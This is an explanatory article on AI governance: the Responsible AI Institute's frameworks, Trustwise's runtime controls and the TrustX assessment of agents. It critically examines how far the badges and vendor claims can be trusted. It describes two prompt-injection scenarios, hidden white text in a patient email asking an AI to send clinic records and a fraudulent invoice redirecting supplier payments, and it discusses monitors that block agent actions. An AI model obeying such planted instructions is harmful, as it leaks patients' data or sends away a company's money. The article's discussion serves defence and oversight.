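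- **Map:** a team describes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm. For a loan model, that might include applicants with irregular incomes.
- **Measure:** the team tests for those harms and tracks them, for example by comparing wrongful refusals across groups.
- **Manage:** the organisation ranks the risks and acts on them, which can mean fixing the model, restricting it or withdrawing it.

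NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the institute aligned its dimensions with these rather than with the functions. In subject, the old dimension "explainability and interpretability" corresponds directly to NIST's "explainable and interpretable". "Bias and fairness" corresponds to "fair, with harmful bias managed", which implies that a team can't remove every bias. "Consumer protection", which had combined privacy with other harms, is closest to "privacy-enhanced" and "safe".

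In the Responsible AI Institute's *RAI Institute Framework Dimensions Now Aligned With NIST AI RMF Characteristics*, Casovan explained why the institute had aligned its framework with NIST's. Practitioners faced too many frameworks, and the institute did not want to add to the confusion. In her account, NIST sets the objectives and the institute's roughly 100 questions guide a company towards them. The shared vocabulary makes results easier to compare.

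The framework is not legally binding. The Responsible AI Institute's *Biden’s EO on AI is a Signal to Industry and Global Partners* contrasted it with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had the force of law. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Texas's 2025 AI law can give legal weight to a voluntary framework. A company that finds its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised one. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation. After that, it faces penalties of up to $200,000 for each violation it can't cure, according to Baker McKenzie's *Lone Star State sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act to governor*. A company that had gone through the institute's questions would at least have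 records to show.

### Who should answer for an AI system

Saxena gives companies more detailed advice than he gives governments. In his 2023 talk he said trust has to come at the start of an AI project and top executives must back it, because a company can't "simply hand it to your IT people". He advised executives to first learn what the technology can and can't do, and to ban employees from using it freely with company data until then. They should also set safety rules and compare possible uses by outcome, complexity and the capacity of their workforce. Next, a team should bring a model into a "clean room" with no internet connection and try one use in a 60-day project with a small budget and clear measures of success.

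Saxena has said little about what board directors should ask, but his advice suggests some questions, such as which uses the company has approved and how it will know whether a project worked. At TEDAI, Jenn Kosar, a PwC partner who advises boards, raised the harder question of whether anyone understands which supplier provides which layer of the system. She doesn't think people really do.

The World Economic Forum (2026) published the view that when an agent acts, "a named executive must own the consequence". Saxena's call for executive backing is vaguer. Naming one executive stops departments from blaming one another. But a bank's agent might draw on customer records, fraud alerts and product data before it writes to a client, and the named executive may run only one of the departments that supply them, so naming that person is fair only if they can also stop the agent.

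Rajeev Ronanki, another TEDAI panellist, gave an example of departments not sharing the work. When he ran AI at the health insurer Anthem, his office was beside that of the head of internal audit, and whenever he released a system, the auditors told him to shut it down. Natasha Allen, a lawyer on the panel, wanted companies to have an audit trail, a kill switch and contracts that settle who bears the risk. Engineers have to build the audit trail and kill switch, lawyers have to write the contracts, and risk staff are best placed to decide when to use the switch.

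In a recent Responsible AI Institute webinar, *3 Ways AI Governance Breaks When AI Starts Acting*, Saxena and leaders from Ally, an American bank, discuss how to classify risk before a system goes live and how to approve automated decisions. In another recent webinar, Simpplr's *How to govern AI in the new agentic age*, he argues that companies should govern a system based on what it does rather than what they call it. By that rule, a "chatbot" that can issue refunds needs tighter control than an "agent" that only drafts memos.

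The Responsible AI Institute's organisational maturity assessment puts much of this advice into practice. According to the institute's *Accelerating Your Responsible AI Journey*, the assessment covers policy and governance, strategy and leadership, people and training, documentation of AI systems, and procurement. The company gets recommendations and a plan for its policies. Companies that buy AI can also get supplier checklists and contract wording, and a parallel assessment covers their suppliers in the same areas. A company can evaluate itself or use an independent evaluator or auditor, depending on how much assurance it needs.

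The assessment can reveal problems that testing one model would not, such as a department buying AI that nobody has reviewed. The institute offers a separate assessment of individual systems because this one can't show that a particular model is sound.

### Does good governance speed adoption?

Saxena also makes a commercial case for governance. "We have an 82% failure rate", he said in SiliconANGLE's *Leading the way in safe AI practices* (2025), explaining that projects weren't reaching production "because people are scared". He gave no source for the figure. At TEDAI, Eva Nahari, a start-up's product chief, cited an MIT report that put the failure rate at 95 percent. Neither number shows that fear is the cause, since projects also fail because they don't work or don't save money.

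Ally, the first American bank to join the Responsible AI Institute, is a better test. It told the institute that it builds controls alongside its AI systems instead of adding them later. It tried its AI platform with a smaller group for more than a year, then opened it to all 10,000 employees in July 2025. Two months later, CIO Dive reported adoption of about 50 percent and some 400,000 prompts, or about 80 per user.

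Uptake was quick at this cautious bank, but that doesn't show that caution caused the quick uptake. Ally (2025) also stresses how much it taught its staff about AI, and there is no similar bank that skipped the controls to compare it with. The year of testing also delayed adoption.

Kosar said that large, mature organisations report better returns and more satisfied customers from this kind of work, but they also have more money and staff than most, and PwC sells the service. BCG's *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* describes how putting every use through the same review slows companies down, because low-risk requests take attention from high-risk ones and teams wait a long time for approval. BCG, a consultancy and member of the institute, offers no data for this observation. The claim that governance speeds adoption is more plausible if it is limited to cases where the depth of the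 review matches the risk.

Even then, voluntary governance mostly reaches companies that were already inclined to be careful. Kosar conceded that start-ups often lack the money or the motive, and Allen said that without a requirement "everyone just has to act very altruistic". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Why regulation is essential to tame tech’s rush for AI* argues that the law should require every company to look for risks and reduce them, "not just the responsible ones".

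Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, makes a related argument about the leading AI developers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, published in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised outside evaluators the same access as employees and the freedom to publish, with limited redactions. Nguyen welcomed this but pointed out that AI companies had often paid the same reviewers for testing and hired away their staff. The institute's 2022 scheme had the same conflict of interest. Nguyen wants a nonprofit to fund the evaluators and an industry body, authorised by Congress, to certify them and enforce standards.

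Ronanki objected at TEDAI that bureaucracy breeds more bureaucracy and that the country can't afford to slow down in a global race. Yet he too wanted AI in clinical care to be safe before hospitals use it, but was content for insurers' paperwork to move faster. A law that covers only high-risk uses would answer much of his objection. The EU has one, but its duties for stand-alone systems don't start until December 2027, and most providers of those systems will then check their own compliance.

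## Generative AI, AI agents and the move to badges, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT came out five months after the institute published its 2022 certification scheme. It didn't fit the scheme well, because the scheme certified one AI system in one use, while a chatbot might be used both to summarise a medical record and to draft a letter, and might also invent a reference. In June 2023 the institute formed a consortium on *generative AI* (AI that produces text, images or code), starting with healthcare. People from England's National Health Service (NHS), Harvard Business School, the University of Cambridge and several companies planned to try out such systems in a shared testbed.

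Saxena said the aim was to make AI "safe and aligned with human values". The Responsible AI Institute (2023) also announced a Generative AI Safety Rating that would cover bias, *hallucination* (when a model makes things up), privacy, intellectual property, transparency and accountability. It compared the rating to the FICO credit score, as CognitiveScale had done with Certifai, but gave no formula. That December it added three benchmarks, covering a company's AI policy, hallucinations and "vendor alignment".

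Trustwise, which Saxena founded, was one of the consortium's industry partners. Trustwise's chief executive at the time was Seth Dobrin, formerly IBM's global chief AI officer. The Responsible AI Institute had earlier appointed Dobrin as its president and a director. By June 2024 Saxena was running Trustwise himself.

### What Trustwise sells

Trustwise launched Optimize:ai that month. Developers connect it to their own generative AI applications to reduce running costs, carbon emissions, data leaks and hallucinations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trustwise launches Optimize:ai to tackle gen AI security and performance/risk management* (2024). Saxena said hallucinations and leaks already got a lot of attention, but alignment didn't get enough. He used "alignment" in a fairly narrow sense, to mean that an AI's output should meet a company's own requirements and its industry's regulations.

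Harmony AI followed in June 2025, when companies were starting to use AI agents, which plan and act as well as produce text. Trustwise divides the product into six "shields". The prompt shield checks for malicious instructions and made-up answers, the MCP shield restricts how an agent uses other software, and the compliance shield compares the agent's behaviour with 17 standards and laws. The other three keep the agent to a brand's tone, limit its computing costs and cut its carbon emissions.

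These are runtime controls, which check and limit an AI system while it is working. In a January 2026 Trustwise release, Saxena said that observing AI behaviour "isn't enough. You have to control and align it." For example, a bank that only reviews its payment agent's log at the end of the week may find a mistaken payment days after the money has left. Trustwise now sells an "AI Control Tower" that intercepts each action before the agent carries it out, checks it against policy, and then allows, blocks or escalates it.

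On the *Inspired Insider* podcast in 2026, Saxena gave an example of what he calls a silent breach. A patient emails a doctor with an ordinary question and adds, in white text that the doctor can't see, an instruction to send the records of everyone who visited the clinic that week. The AI that helps with the reply reads both and may follow the instruction. A simple permission check wouldn't prevent this, because the AI is allowed to read records and send email. The safeguard has to check whether this patient has a right to those records.

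Runtime control also addresses a weakness of the 2022 scheme, under which a bank could retrain a model the day after it was certified and keep the logo. A spending limit still applies after the model changes. Harder judgements, such as whether an email contains a trick, are less reliable. Trustwise's engine relies partly on small language models, which can miss a bad action or block a good one.

In its January release, Trustwise claims an 83 percent cut in operating costs and a 64 percent cut in carbon emissions "across deployments". It had published both figures seven months earlier. The release also describes four customers. A healthcare platform cut emissions by 64 percent, a large financial institution cut them by 20 percent, and none of the four cut costs by as much as 83 percent. The headline figures look more like best cases than averages.

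The company also claims "90-100%" alignment with its customers' policies. At 90 percent, an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day could make 100 that break policy. In the same release, Saxena promises to make autonomous AI "provably safe", a much stronger claim than these figures support.

The "82% failure rate" for AI projects that Saxena gave SiliconANGLE has no traceable source. The nearest figure comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Gupta's *Why Your AI Project Will Probably Fail* summarises that report as finding that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail. RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, which is a good way to learn why projects fail but can't establish how many do.

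Other estimates are lower. S&P Global (2025) found that the average organisation scrapped 46 percent of its trial projects before production. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* estimates that organisations abandon at least 50 percent of generative AI projects after a trial, and attributes this to poor data, weak risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. The weak risk controls fit Saxena's explanation that fear keeps projects out of production, as do the privacy and trust concerns that S&P Global lists among the obstacles.

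### From policy to practice

In February 2025, after a six-month review, the Responsible AI Institute announced that it was moving "from policy to practice". It gave two main reasons: governments were retreating from oversight, as shown by President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order and the EU's withdrawal of a proposed law on AI liability, and companies were rushing to adopt agents for fear of missing out. It supported the second with a garbled statistic, that 51 percent of companies had deployed agents and "another 78%" planned to, which adds up to 129 percent. Jeff Easley, its general manager, said members needed risk management tools and independent verification as well as policy advice.

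The institute planned to use AI agents in its own work and to offer members six AI tools, including a monitor for live systems, an assistant for writing company policies, and a tool that would attack agents to find their weaknesses. It also introduced RAISE Pathways, a programme of assessments and badges. A *badge* is the mark the institute gives to a system or organisation it has assessed.

Saxena defended the change in an article for the Responsible AI Institute that relied heavily on *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 paper by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues. He called the paper a "foundational roadmap". It lists questions that researchers have yet to answer, including several about what a badge is supposed to establish. Saxena takes from it the problems of evaluating several agents that work together, making AI robust against attack, and preventing unauthorised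 retraining.

He then promises that a forthcoming badge for agents "rigorously scores and verifies" their robustness, so that members can "confidently deploy" them. If researchers don't yet know how to evaluate groups of agents reliably, a badge can't establish that those groups are robust. It could still support a smaller claim, such as that an agent resisted a specific list of known attacks on a given date. A buyer would find that useful if the badge included the list.

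The Responsible AI Institute has also been inconsistent about what a badge is. On its home page it says, "We issue badges, not certifications", and that it is not a compliance auditor. But its *Verification Badges* describes badges as the reward for completing a "certification program" with four "certification levels". RAISE Pathways mainly covers an organisation's governance and includes required training. The institute has a separate programme, TrustX, for individual agents and systems.

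### A payment agent goes through TrustX

The Responsible AI Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* divides TrustX into four steps: classify the system's risk, decide which controls it needs, check the evidence that those controls exist and work, and issue a badge. For finance, the institute (2026) bases the classification on autonomy, authority, reach and persistence. The table applies the ordinary meanings of those words to two made-up agents that pay a company's suppliers.

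| Criterion | What it concerns | Lower-risk agent | Higher-risk agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much it does without a person | Prepares payments for a clerk to approve | Sends payments itself |
| Authority | What it may decide | Up to $500, to approved suppliers | Up to $50,000, to any account |
| Reach | Which systems and data it can use | Invoices and the payment queue | Also email, contracts and customer records |
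| Persistence | How long it works and what it remembers | Handles one invoice and stops | Runs all week and remembers earlier messages |

The criteria matter most in combination. Suppose an agent may send up to $500 at a time, makes 200 payments a day without approval, and remembers account details. A fraudster sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to send every supplier's payments to the fraudster's account. The agent could then lose $100,000 in a day without exceeding its $500 limit. Capping daily payments to any newly changed account at $5,000 would cut the loss to $5,000, and a phone call to the supplier before the first payment might prevent it.

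For the third step, an assessor could plant such an invoice in a *sandbox*, a test environment with no real money, and see whether the payment stops. Under the 2022 questions, a company earned credit mostly for describing its safeguards, so testing them would be a real improvement. If the agent passes, the company receives the badge, a score and a file of evidence. The institute also offers anonymised comparisons with other systems.

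Its finance programme uses a fuller model with 12 dimensions. The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* promises free public access to the scoring rules, which would let outsiders check, for example, whether a good average score can hide a dangerous level of authority. That is a welcome change, since the institute's *Everyone Wants to Deploy AI. Few Have Consistent Governance* had called TrustX "our proprietary framework". Members still get fuller tools than the public, and only the two membership tiers for large enterprises and strategic partners include agent verification.

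The institute overstates the legal pressure to buy any of this. It says that six regulatory frameworks "now require documented AI governance":

| Framework | What it is | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A law | Yes, though many duties have yet to start |
| NIST AI RMF | US government guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international standard | Only if a company commits to it, for example in a contract |
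| SR 11-7 | Federal Reserve guidance on banks' models | Not as law, though bank supervisors have used it |
| OWASP | A security community that publishes lists of risks | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attacks on AI systems | No |

Further down the same page, the institute describes only the EU law as binding. A bank has good reasons to document how it governs a payment agent, but four or five of these six don't require it to. The institute also promises that "Your regulator recognizes" a TrustX badge, but it doesn't name any regulator that does.

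### Health, finance and the first badges

TrustX Health came first, in December 2025. The institute launched it with the University of Cambridge's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab, the health think tank The King's Fund, and Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, one of 15 regional networks that NHS England set up to spread new ideas. The Responsible AI Institute's *New national Agentic AI initiative launched for health and care* (2025) describes a "trusted AI technology" badge for agents, with monitoring and renewal as they change. The partners planned to start with non-clinical uses, which is sensible because a scheduling error usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis. Early work had begun at Sussex Partnership, an NHS trust.

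Founders of six health technology companies are helping to design TrustX Health. They know how their products work in clinics, but they also sell the kind of product the badge is meant to evaluate. At the launch, the partners demonstrated an open-source Trust Score, whose technical paper was still listed for discussion.

The Responsible AI Institute launched TrustX for Finance in June 2026 with U.S. Bank and the British bank NatWest as founding members. It said banks would be able to use a sandbox to test agents that make payments, including under attack, before using them with real customers. In the announcement, Saxena argued that banks can't safely use rules designed for "static systems" to approve AI that acts by itself. The programme also covers AI that banks buy from suppliers and existing systems that agents can reach. Many internal reviews of new models would miss these. Charter members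 vote on what becomes the standard, so banks will help write the rules for their own agents.

In November the Responsible AI Institute (2026) opened the TrustX Assurance Lab to test the controls on autonomous AI. The lab is less than a month old and too new to judge.

The clearest example of a badge so far is the organisational governance badge that the Responsible AI Institute gave to the chipmaker AMD, one of its members. The institute evaluated how AMD handles accountability, risk and ethical standards, and called it the first hardware company to earn the badge. The badge covers AMD's governance and can't show that any particular AI system is safe. The launch announcements for health and finance don't name an agent that has passed or failed TrustX. The institute's public registry lists only organisations that it has verified.

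### One organisation, two jobs

Under the 2022 scheme, the institute wrote the rules and trained separate firms to apply them. It now advertises that it does both the writing and the applying itself: "We are the standard-setter and the verifier." This is simpler for members and may make scores more consistent, because one team applies the rules. But nobody outside the institute has to check that team's work. The institute had wanted the Standards Council of Canada to approve the old scheme, but it doesn't mention any accreditor for TrustX.

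The institute also depends financially on the organisations it assesses. Saxena told SiliconANGLE in 2024 that members paid an annual fee for a number of hours they could use for education, assessments or certification. AI Magazine gives the institute's 2024 revenue as $1.74 million, so losing a few large members could hurt its finances. The institute claims on its *Practical support for responsible AI governance* page to have "no vendor agenda and no commercial stake in your AI systems". The same page offers consultancies and software platforms a licence to use TrustX with their own clients, which gives the institute a commercial interest in selling assurance for AI systems even if it has no stake in the systems themselves.

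Saxena's roles make vendor neutrality harder to establish. He is executive chairman of the institute and chief executive of Trustwise, which sells controls for the kind of agent that TrustX assesses. The institute had an earlier, similar tie to CognitiveScale, which he also chaired and which helped design and pilot the institute's 2021 beta.

Trustwise and the Responsible AI Institute use very similar methods. On the podcast, Saxena said that Trustwise classifies an AI system's risk, recommends controls and runs simulations to see whether they work. Those are essentially the first three steps of TrustX. In April 2025 the Responsible AI Institute (2025) advertised a badge programme with more than 1,100 controls and 17 standards. Two months later Trustwise also advertised more than 1,100 controls and 17 standards, and neither organisation explained the match in its announcement.

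Some of the same people are also involved with both Trustwise and the institute. Hatim Abdulhussein, who heads Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, praised his organisation's partnership with Trustwise in June 2025, six months before his organisation launched TrustX Health with the institute. Paul Dongha of NatWest, who chairs TrustX for Finance, endorsed Trustwise in January 2026 after a trial at the bank that he said had cut costs and delays.

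None of this shows that a Trustwise customer has had an easier assessment. Saxena may be asking people he already knows to help, and someone who builds controls for agents should know a lot about how agents fail. The greater risk is in how the institute writes its criteria. Its finance programme tests for runtime enforcement, which Trustwise sells. That is a reasonable requirement for software that moves money, but a rival with a different approach might fairly question who decided how much weight it should carry.

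The Responsible AI Institute publishes some safeguards. Anyone can inspect the open part of its scoring, badges come up for renewal, and the institute can revoke them after giving the holder a chance to fix the problem. It added three people to its governing board in 2026, including Suraj Srinivasan, a Harvard Business School professor. More directors may help, but the institute's descriptions of TrustX and its badges don't explain whether Saxena stays out of decisions about Trustwise's customers or competitors. The institute could easily publish a short rule on this. Charity Navigator, which rates American nonprofits, marks the institute "no" for financial statements and for posting its tax form on its website.

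### What assessors can publish

In his September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen welcomed Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to let outside evaluators publish freely, with limited redactions. TrustX doesn't appear to give its assessors the same freedom.

TrustX gives the detailed evidence to the company under assessment and anonymises its comparisons. In the finance programme, banks keep full ownership of their agents' logic and of the "testing artifacts", and the institute doesn't mention any right for assessors to publish their findings against a bank's wishes. A customer might therefore learn that a payment agent has a badge without learning which tests it failed before earning it. Banks have a good reason for some secrecy, since a report on a weakness in a live payment agent would help thieves. Limited redactions could protect such details and still let the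 public read the rest.
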